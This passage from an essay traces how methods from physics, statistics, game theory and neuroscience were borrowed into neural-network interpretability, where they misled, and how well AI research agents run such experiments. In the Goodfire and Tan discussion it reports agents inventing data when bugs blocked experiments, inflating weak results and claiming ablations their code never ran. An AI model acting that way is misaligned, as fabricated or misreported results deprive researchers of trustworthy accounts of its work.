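Transformers learn by predicting the next word or symbol, so Shai and colleagues expected a trained transformer's activations to contain these probabilities:

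| Computational mechanics (source) | Transformer (target) |
|---|---|
| Process that generates the data | Source of the training text |
| Observations so far | Text so far |
| Observer's probabilities | Activations |
| Updating after each observation | Change in activations from one position in the text to the next |

They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. An observer's probabilities for the three states add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this process the theory predicts that the points form an intricate fractal. The researchers found the fractal in the best flat projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point. In a second process, many histories lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further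 ahead. The network represented these histories differently. Distances between its activations followed distances between the observer's probabilities closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This is essentially the comparison that representational similarity analysis makes.

In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Riechers dates the key theorem to about 2001. It implies that a perfect predictor of the next symbol also predicts the whole future as well as possible. That makes the gross lag 23 years and the net lag, counted from the first transformer language models, six.

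Riechers had done his doctorate in the group that developed computational mechanics. Shai, a neuroscientist, had come across the theory about eight years earlier and talked about it constantly, but had never managed to apply it. He and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to think of a way to use it on neural networks, and Gietelink Oldenziel later took the idea to Riechers. Shai and Riechers both doubted that it would work, and Riechers told Gietelink Oldenziel, "I know comp. mech., you don't". The theory is about states that change over time, while a transformer is a feed-forward network, in which information passes through the layers once and doesn't loop back.

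They had matched time in the theory to the wrong thing in the transformer. A transformer's activations change from one word of the text to the next, and the theory applies to that change, even though information doesn't loop back through the layers. Riechers says he realized this through further conversations with Gietelink Oldenziel, and then learned the details of transformers from Shai.

### The lags compared

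The net lag depends heavily on what counts as a suitable target. The table gives two options: the large image-recognition networks that appeared in 2012 and the transformer language models that appeared in 2018.

| Method | Source published | First use in interpretability | Gross lag | Net lag from 2012 | Net lag from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | 2001 | 2020 | 19 years | 8 years | 2 years |
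| Representational similarity analysis | About 2008 | About 2017 | 9 years | 5 years | Already in use |
| Singular learning theory | 2009 | 2023 | 14 years | 11 years | 5 years |
| Computational mechanics | About 2001 | 2024 | 23 years | 12 years | 6 years |

One could also argue for a much earlier date, because small neural networks existed before any of these methods. If they count as suitable targets, each method's net lag equals its gross lag. This is a serious possibility for computational mechanics. Shai and Riechers objected at first that transformers don't feed information back into themselves, but that objection doesn't apply to recurrent networks, which researchers had been training to predict the next word since at least 2010.

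### Why it took so long

A lack of models and computing power explains part of the delay for mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to a model released only the year before. It explains less of the delay for computational mechanics, because the transformer that produced the fractal was tiny and a university laboratory could have trained one as soon as the design was published in 2017.

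More of the delay is explained by researchers not seeing a need for causal methods. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history of these methods in interpretability, write that researchers in the 1990s could often understand a network by reading its parameters, so they had little reason to intervene on its parts. Large networks made that impossible after 2012. Researchers then relied for years on faster methods that find correlations, such as probes, and Mueller and colleagues think criticism of probes probably pushed researchers towards causal methods. The first interventions on neurons came in 2017 and 2018, and the approach spread after 2020.

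The physicists' lack of interest was more a matter of taste. Riechers recalls discussing neural networks in his research group in about 2016 and dismissing them as unprincipled. He told Mahalingam in an interview (*Understanding intelligence*, 2025) that he paid them little attention until they started to work very well. Shai began to change direction after ChatGPT came out, and Murfet after he read about how predictably networks improve with scale. The success of AI gave all three a reason to look for a connection. Nobody had that reason in 2009, no matter what they had read.

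Researchers also hadn't read each other's work, even in neighbouring fields. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups who studied the same language models with similar methods. One published at conferences on language processing. The other, which grew out of AI safety, shared most of its work on blogs and forums until mid-2023. The second group repeatedly reinvented tools that the first already had, and the first often didn't know that the second existed. These researchers had no deep structural match to recognize and just needed to read a few more papers.

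The remaining cause is failure to see the fit, and the record of it is unusually clear. Three people who knew a theory well considered whether it applied, and all three doubted it at first. They had more trouble judging the fit than noticing that there might be one, as later happened with sparse autoencoders. But this didn't delay them for long. Shai first discussed the idea with Gietelink Oldenziel in about late 2022, and the fractal result appeared in May 2024. So only about a year and a half of the 23-year lag came after somebody had suggested the match, and for most of the time before that, nobody seems to have asked whether the theory applied.

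### What each view would predict

If breadth matters most, a method should cross over soon after one person or team knows both fields. The mediation case fits this well, because Nevo knew causal inference and Belinkov knew language networks. The other two well-documented cases fit less neatly, because the experts rejected the match even when somebody showed it to them. Still, Riechers could have learned what he didn't know about transformers from published papers. A model that had read those papers and the physics might have avoided his mistake, if it could reason about which part of a transformer corresponds to time.

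The recognition view predicts that importers will have worked with the target system. Vig and Belinkov had, but Murfet and Riechers were theorists, and Shai's ten years of experiments were on animals. Shai says those experiments had given him strong intuitions about what intelligence requires, such as recurrent connections, and that ChatGPT proved them wrong. His experience seems to have made the match harder to see, much as experience discouraged mathematicians from the construction that settled the unit distance problem. The view does better on source knowledge, since somebody with years of practice in the theory took part in both cases, although Riechers had to be persuaded by someone who, in his opinion, didn't know the theory.

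That last fact fits the trial view. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested two matches to experts before anyone could say exactly why they should work, and both led to research programmes. His suggestions did the same job as the hint given to Gick and Holyoak's students. A small experiment then helped to settle whether the match with computational mechanics worked. Riechers told Mahalingam that he and Shai "tried the smallest possible thing we could", and it worked better than they had hoped. But this test was informative because the theory predicted a very specific shape that a network was unlikely to produce by accident, and most borrowed methods don't come with such a prediction. It is also unclear how many other experts Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to about ideas that failed, so his success rate could be high or very low.

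### Matches that nobody has made

All of these cases are successful borrowings. If a method from 1985 would solve an important problem in interpretability but nobody has noticed, it won't appear in any history of the field. Failed attempts are nearly as hard to find, because few people write about them. The accounts also rely on the memories of people whose projects succeeded.

Borrowing looks faster than it is when the average leaves out methods that would fit but that nobody has borrowed yet. The four gross lags in the table average about 16 years. Suppose four other methods, all published in 2000, would also fit but remain unused in interpretability. Their lags are already 26 years and still growing, so including them would raise the average to at least 21. The real number of such methods could be zero or several hundred. This bias matters most for the recognition view, because the matches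 that are hardest to recognize are also the most likely to be missing from the table.

Lists of methods proposed for borrowing partly avoid this problem. In 2024, He et al. reviewed methods from neuroscience and cognitive science and picked out those they thought interpretability researchers should use more. These include psychophysics, which measures how responses change as a stimulus changes, and neuroethology, which studies the neural basis of natural behaviour. Researchers can now track every method on the list, including any that nobody adopts or that turn out not to fit. But such a list contains only matches that somebody has already noticed, so researchers can't use it to measure how long the noticing took, only how long adoption takes afterwards.

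## Borrowed methods whose apparent fit misled researchers

Successful imports show how researchers find a method that fits, but not how they come to accept one that doesn't. Doubts about sparse autoencoders are still unresolved, while for five other imports, researchers have worked out which validity condition failed. Many of the original experiments used networks that are now old and small, so this section also reports later results where they exist.

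### Influence functions

Statisticians often want to know how much a single observation affects a result. Influence functions, which date from the 1970s, estimate this without repeating the analysis. For example, if ten numbers have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14, the influence function predicts that deleting the 14 will change the mean by (5 − 14)/10, or −0.9. The true change is −1, because the other nine numbers average 4.

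According to Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Koh and Liang brought the method to machine learning in 2017. A training example takes the place of the observation, and the network's parameters take the place of the mean. With N training examples, deleting example z should change the parameters by about

(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L(z) is the network's loss, or error, on the example, ∇L(z) is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and H describes how the average loss curves. Researchers could then ask which examples were responsible for an answer without retraining the network for each one.

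The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl (technically, strongly convex) and that the parameters are at the bottom. A large network's loss has many low points, and developers often stop training before they reach one. H may then have no inverse. Koh and Liang added a damping term to H to make the calculation possible.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that the estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image networks but often wrong for deep, wide ones. Bae and colleagues then compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining and found three main reasons for the mismatch:

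- Retraining from scratch can end at a different low point than continuing from the current parameters.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining also changes the parameters in ways that have nothing to do with the deleted example.

The three gaps arise because the formula closely approximates a different quantity, not because of a mistake in the calculation. Bae and colleagues call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the network would change if one removed the example's effect while keeping the parameters and predictions close to their current values. For most networks, the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps.

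Bae and colleagues defined this quantity with the formula in mind, so the good match is partly by design. The quantity is still useful, for example for finding mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the new interpretation for language models, and recent work still relies on it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the corrected method to weight the examples that steer a model's activations, while *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks its estimates for groups of examples against the new quantity rather than against retraining. But a document's owner still can't reliably use the method to learn how the network would have turned out without that document.

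### Shapley values

If three partners run a business, the Shapley value gives each of them the average amount they add to the profits, over every order in which they could have joined. Researchers use it to explain a model's output by treating the input's features, such as a loan applicant's income and age, as the partners and the output as the profits.

Calculating Shapley values requires a payoff for every subset of players. A business can run without one of its partners, but a loan model cannot run without a value for income. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that models aren't coalitional games by default, so someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) examine the two usual choices in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

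One way to handle missing features is to average the model's output over realistic inputs that share the known features. A feature the model ignores can then get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. The other way is to fill in the missing features independently of the known ones, which can create impossible inputs. If one feature is always the product of two others, for example, the method will test the model on inputs that break this rule. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 demonstration that exploited this with models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the explanations made them look fair.

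A small example is enough to expose the problem. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1. For an input where both features are 1, these are the payoffs:

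| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Feature 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. Yet feature 1 alone guarantees the output, and changing feature 2 would make no difference. The scores correctly divide up the difference between this output and the average output, but somebody who asks which feature mattered probably wants to know something else.

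Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result. It covers SHAP, the best-known tool based on Shapley values, and other methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. For flexible models such as neural networks, two models can have identical scores even though raising a feature increases one model's output and decreases the other's. Someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example with a single feature:

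f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

If x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. At x = 1, the output is at its maximum of 2, so any change to x lowers it. The feature gets a credit of +2, which might wrongly suggest that a larger x would raise the output further.

The theorems concern the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that these methods failed in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend the more direct approach of specifying the question, then changing the feature and running the model many times.

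Shapley values are still informative when a model adds up the effects of independent features. They also suit problems where the players can actually be absent. Worked examples in a prompt qualify, because a prompt without some of them is still an ordinary prompt. For other problems, Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but redefine the payoff. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends a version of the method for explaining how language models interpret financial text, so researchers have not abandoned it.

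### Removing parts of a network

Neuropsychologists infer what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after damage to it. Interpretability researchers similarly ablate part of a network, by replacing its output with zeros or with values from another input, and measure how much the network's answer changes. Concluding from a small change that the part does little assumes that the rest of the network works as it did before.

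McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the answer and how much worse the answer became without that layer. Removing a layer should do at least as much harm as losing its direct contribution, because later layers also lose part of their input. For most prompts and layers, it did less harm. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more and partly made up for the loss. They had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could have made the model robust to damage.

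*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how removing parts of a model can mislead researchers about what those parts do. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 scores "Mary" above "John" by a margin of 2.57. Three attention heads supply much of the signal for the name, but removing all three reduces the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head in any test of individual heads in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of each head's removal twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them. This method ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

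Researchers disagree about whether these backups are really dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They propose that a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 normally and +0.2 without the signal. Its contribution rises because the ablation removed the signal it was opposing, though it can look as if the component switched on to compensate. In four models, 68 of 81 components responded reliably to changes in the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ. The test used true-or-false questions and components associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. *When Bigger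 Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten heads from another small model one at a time. The response from backup heads grew while the suppression from other heads almost disappeared, so more than one mechanism may be at work.

A large drop in performance after ablation is still good evidence that the model depended on that part for the task, but a small drop is little evidence that it didn't unless researchers also remove the likely substitutes.

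### Locating a fact and editing it

Causal tracing derives from causal mediation analysis. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Researchers add random noise to the name "Space Needle", lowering that probability to 0.1%. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brings "Seattle" back, those layers seem to hold the fact.

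In medicine, a mediator is an obvious place to intervene. If a drug does harm only because it leads patients to take aspirin, doctors can stop the aspirin. By the same reasoning, someone who wants the model to name a different city should edit the layers that hold the fact. ROME, an editing method from 2022, was based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model holds it. It used average tracing results to choose its layer, and it worked very well.

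Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. If the assumption were right, edits at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, should have worked best on facts that tracing placed there. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at that layer (−0.13) and close to zero at most others. ROME's average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

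Because nearly every edit worked, there was little variation for tracing to explain, so these correlations alone are weak evidence. But Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, and three other editing methods. Once they accounted for which layer was edited, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that editing one layer can override what the others contribute.

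A successful edit is also poor evidence that the edited part of a model is where a behavior is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to pick out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. Simple edits to those heads made the model more truthful than the same kind of edit to random heads did. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads often did just as well. For 5 of 24 heads chosen at random, editing that head alone worked about as well as retraining the whole model.

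Newer studies also find that tracing is only a rough guide. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing pointed to roughly but not exactly the same layers, so the researchers chose where to edit by measuring what worked. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Tracing can still show where information about a subject passes through a model. It also drew attention to the last part of the subject's name, which turned out to be a good place to edit.

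### Dead salmon, microprocessors and random networks

Brain-imaging researchers look for brain regions whose activity correlates with a task, much as interpretability researchers look for activations that correlate with a property of the input. Both need evidence that their analysis would find nothing in a system that isn't doing the task.

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested many spots in the brain without correcting for their number, found some that seemed to respond. If researchers test 10,000 spots and accept any result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, about 500 will pass even when there is nothing to find.

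*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model that has random parameters. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the activations also did better than chance, and the correction doesn't address this result. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so the probe detects a real signal that the network never learned to compute.

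The appropriate control is a comparison with a random network, as in Heap and colleagues' test of sparse autoencoders. As early as 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reported that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, could still look plausible after they randomized the network's parameters. Later studies got convincing explanations of random networks from several other methods, including methods for finding circuits, the groups of components behind a behaviour. For probes, the control removes some false discoveries and makes other effects look much smaller, but it can't determine which of several explanations is right if they all fit the trained network equally well.

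Another useful control is to test a method on a system that people already understand. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of an old microprocessor running three video games. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game but not the other two. Those transistors did general-purpose work that the game happened to need, but a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have concluded that each was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Ablation can therefore mislead even when no other part compensates for the loss, because showing that a part is necessary doesn't show what it does.

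### Which failures reading could have predicted

| Method | Warning available in advance | What still took experiments | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The derivation assumes convexity | How badly the estimates fail in deep networks | Breadth for the warning, recognition for its importance |
| Shapley values | A game needs a payoff for every subset | Very little | Breadth |
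| Ablation | People can recover after brain damage | Whether a network with fixed parameters compensates | Mostly breadth |
| Causal tracing | No clear warning | Whether edits work best where tracing points | Trial |
| Imaging-style analysis | The salmon study and earlier statistics | Which control suits a network | Mostly breadth |

Shapley values are the strongest example for the view that breadth of reading limits borrowing. Kumar and colleagues quote a 1994 game theory textbook that called one of the method's axioms "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The axiom, additivity, says that a player's share of two games combined is the sum of their shares in each. Nobody needed to train a network to see that additivity may be a strange requirement for an explanation, or that a model's features, unlike players, can't be absent. A well-read system that could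 reason carefully might have raised both objections before anyone borrowed the method.

Ablation is a less clear-cut case. Neuropsychologists had long known that other regions can take over after brain damage, so a system that had read their work should have thought that networks might compensate too, though only an experiment could confirm it. Patients usually recover over weeks or months, as the brain changes, whereas a network compensates immediately, without any change to its parameters. A sensible reader could therefore have decided that the warning didn't apply to networks, and McGrath and colleagues were surprised that compensation happened without dropout.

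The researchers who imported influence functions knew about the assumption. They added damping, and the estimates worked reasonably well on small networks. They couldn't tell from the written condition how much a violation would matter, and mathematical methods often still work when their assumptions are violated. This supports the recognition view's claim that judging fit can take experience with the target, although here the experience came from systematic tests that anyone can now read about.

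Causal tracing fits the trial view best, because researchers can edit each layer and keep the one that works. But trial alone would have found a useful tool without exposing the wrong explanation of why it worked. ROME scored 99% on its own test, which seemed to confirm the theory behind its choice of layer. Hase and colleagues found the problem by checking whether edits worked better on the facts that tracing placed in the edited layer.

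All of these warnings look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Every source field has many caveats, and most of them don't matter for a given target. A system that listed every assumption behind every method would then have to filter the warnings, as it already has to filter candidate methods.

In all five cases, researchers noticed the source and used the method before anyone had properly tested how well it fitted. It took about a year to find the problem with causal tracing and three years to show how fragile influence functions were in deep networks. Judging fit is therefore a separate skill from noticing a source. It involves working out what a method assumes, guessing which assumptions the target might violate, and designing a comparison whose result would differ if it did. Wide reading helps most with working out the assumptions, while experience with networks helps more with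 the other two steps.

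## Whether agents that run interpretability experiments gain the needed familiarity

Language models have read the warnings that come with most borrowed methods, but they may lack experience of how networks behave. Since 2024, agents built on these models have run experiments on other networks, so they could now gain that experience. They run the experiments fairly well but often misread the results, and most start each project with no memory of earlier ones.

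### How the agents work

MAIA, a 2024 system by Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues, was one of the first interpretability agents. It designed its own experiments and revised its hypotheses based on the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most earlier systems, people chose the experiments and a language model only interpreted the output.

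Haklay and colleagues built a similar agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits. One of them is the circuit that GPT-2 uses to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. Researchers already know which attention heads matter for this, and the agent has to work out what each one does:

1. It reads the latest results, beginning with a standard set for ten sentences.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses.
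3. It chooses experiments that could separate them. It can look up which words the head attends to, translate activations partway through the network into words, or replace the head's output with its output for another sentence. It can also write new sentences, for instance with a company and a client in place of Mary and John, to see whether the head needs people's names.
4. It goes back to the first step, or stops and states its conclusion.

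The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls for each component.

### Whether running the experiments helps

Haklay and colleagues also gave the same language model a fixed set of results all at once, with no way to request more. On six circuits that people had already explained, its explanations matched the human ones about as often as the agent's did.

This is the closest anyone has come to comparing running experiments with reading, and it counts against the idea that hands-on work is essential. But the test was weak. Claude had memorized the Mary and John circuit, including the head numbers, and could guess at some of the other circuits. It did use the evidence, since both systems got much worse when the researchers mixed the results with more than about 70% scrambled data. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous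 word, but in 150 ordinary passages it attended most to that word only 42% of the time.

A second measure tests whether the heads in a group are interchangeable, so it doesn't rely on human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their parameters should hardly change the network's behaviour. On this measure, the agent's groupings were better than the reader's for two circuits and worse for three, and most differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

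Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, dealt with memorization by using 84 small networks that implement known programs. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. It can try up to three hypotheses per component. The researchers then removed either the observation or the testing. These are the percentages of networks whose overall task each version identified:

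| Model running the agent | Full loop | Without observation | Without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Contact with the network clearly helped Gemini and Claude. It is hard to say whether it helped GPT-5.4, because the difference of three points amounts to only two or three networks. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans for testing its hypotheses, and those hypotheses usually followed from what it had observed, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked, compared with 93% of Claude's. Khan and colleagues conclude that testing hypotheses is harder than producing them.

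Agents don't always run the experiments they could. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code intervened on the network in 15 cases and relied on observation in 12. In the other four, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did (77% each), but was worse at explaining individual components. Because an agent can identify the overall task without loading the network, its score on that measure is poor evidence that it knows the network well.

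### Misreading the results

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten agents on a more open search. An agent gets a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features. It writes sample texts, sees which features respond, and submits the one that best represents the concept. The score is the average of three measures:

- **Prominence:** how highly the feature ranks among all features on relevant texts, compared with a feature that experts chose.
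- **Selectivity:** how well it separates relevant texts from similar but irrelevant ones.
- **Steering:** how much the model expresses the concept when researchers add the feature's direction to its activations.

These are averages over 20 concepts for some of the agents:

| Feature chosen by | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
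| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding selective features but much worse at finding ones that steer the model. Their tool only measured how features respond to text, so they couldn't test steering with a candidate before submitting it and had to guess its effect from correlations. At least some of the expert features also came from public steering presets, presumably chosen because they steer well. The gap may therefore reflect what the agents were allowed to try more than what they could learn. An agent with a steering tool might close much of it.

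The agents' mistakes in reading their own measurements are harder to excuse. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English version (4.5) than to the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, dismissed a very strong response to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. Agents could also be careful, as when Opus 5 tested a promising candidate for a "cat" feature on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter" and rejected it because it responded to both.

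Running more experiments did not reliably lead to better choices. Kimi K3 came first with about five requests per concept, while Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 21 and came sixth. The agents' ranking had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model ability. Within a single session, reasoning seems to matter more than the amount of contact with the network, as the careful version of the breadth view would predict.

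Success on artificial networks may not carry over to real ones either. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. HyVE correctly explained 8 of the 10 components with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 with GPT-5.4, and 1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been the best at identifying the tasks of the small networks. Gemini often mistook a signal that merely correlated with the answer for a cause of it. This was only one circuit, but human researchers also made that mistake with several borrowed methods.

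### What Goodfire found

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, a 2025 report from an interpretability company, contains evidence for both the breadth view and the recognition view. The company was studying Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and found that it behaves differently when it processes the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. It was obvious to an agent that these are the stop codons, which mark where the instructions for a protein end, though a specialist in AI might see nothing special about them.

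Few AI researchers know both subjects well, so broad reading was an advantage here. But the agent only had to recognize a familiar textbook fact about three short strings, without having to see that two distant problems share a structure.

The same agents were poor at judging their own experiments. Goodfire thinks they lacked the tacit expertise researchers use to know when to give up, when to keep trying, and when a result is too good to be true. The agents sometimes invented data when a bug blocked the real experiment, or described a weak result as a "meaningful signal". They also mistook bugs for breakthroughs, for instance by accepting 100% accuracy from obviously faulty code.

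In a talk that November, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) described similar problems. Some agents reported removing parts of a network when their code had not removed them. Tan argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to trusting them.

Goodfire expected many of these faults to disappear as models improved, and found that a second model could already catch some of them. For example, GPT-5 spotted an error in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. So part of the missing expertise may be ordinary care, which doesn't take years in a laboratory to acquire. It is less clear that a second model would notice a subtler problem, such as a method that runs correctly and gives plausible results but doesn't suit the network.

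### Choosing among methods that already fit

Mechanist, a system from August 2026, comes closest to doing interpretability research from beginning to end. It proposes a hypothesis, runs experiments, checks the results and revises. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave it one claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the papers themselves, and asked it to test the claims. Three human experts scored the reliability of its work:

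| Aspect | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87% |
| Design of experiments | 83% |
| Running of experiments | 92% |
| Analysis of results | 87% |

Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower. It sometimes used a more familiar method instead of the one a claim required, or chose one strength for an intervention without checking whether another would work better.

Mechanist chooses from 32 methods that its designers supplied, each with working code, instructions, and a list of common failures. The methods include Shapley values, activation patching and sparse autoencoders, which people had already brought into interpretability and spent years testing. Choosing well among them takes skill. The results suggest that written advice can replace some experience, but they cannot show that the system would recognize a suitable method outside the library.

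Mechanist can also search 43 million papers from 26 fields. It borrowed from psychology the distinction between what is true and what a particular person believes, and used it to study how language models answer questions about each. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, switching off one attention head cut accuracy at reporting another person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy at answering the factual question despite that belief stayed at 71%. The borrowing was useful but fairly safe, because the experiments used standard interpretability methods and other researchers had already found that language models confuse knowledge and belief.

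Mechanist produced less varied hypotheses without access to its database of papers. Wang and colleagues also report that its hypotheses were better than those of two other systems, but the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and there is good reason to doubt its judgments.

### Judging which research to do

On TASTE, a test of judging safety research proposals, Claude Fable 5 scored 60% and people scored an estimated 77%. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance, and most other models were near chance too. The test has so few pairs of proposals that the standard deviation from guessing is about 5 points, so even Fable's result is only just distinguishable from luck.

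The human figure applies to fairly clear cases. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals, and the researchers at first agreed on only 53% of comparisons. After discussing their scores in pairs, they agreed on 68% of the judgements they felt most confident about. The benchmark includes only confident judgements in which the two proposals were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

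Some of the models' errors had little to do with inexperience. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though the instructions warned against this. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable also did much better when it reasoned for longer, and scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

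Experience doesn't settle these questions for people either. About a quarter of the researchers' disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Hands-on work should improve these expectations, but people with up to four years of it still disagreed.

TASTE also leaves out most of what matters for borrowing. It supplies both proposals, so nobody has to think of one, and it doesn't check whether either would work. The human proposals behind it came from oversight, the control of untrusted models and other parts of AI safety, not from interpretability. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' post announcing the benchmark added that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and information.

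Models seem to need this kind of judgement much less when they can measure success. One set of agents did far better than human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and these agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues say the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

One of the agents' ideas used probability theory to estimate when the weak model was likely to be wrong, then combined the weak model's labels with the strong model's own opinions. The method needs those opinions to be informative. It worked well in the original experiments but not on the production-scale model, because the strong model's opinions there, at least as the researchers measured them, carried too little information. The agents had spent hundreds of hours on the original experiments, but nothing in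 their task, including the score, rewarded them for finding out where an idea would stop working.

### Whether the experience accumulates

A human researcher who has spent a year on neural networks brings that experience to the next project. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so an agent keeps what it has learned only as text, in its transcript or in files. If a new session starts without that text, the agent no longer has the experience.

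Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured how much it helps agents to keep their conversation, code and results from earlier problems rather than start afresh each time. Five agents worked through series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for most problems.

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their records than when they started afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they were ahead by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the end the lead was 1.2 points, and three of the five did no better than they had without their records.

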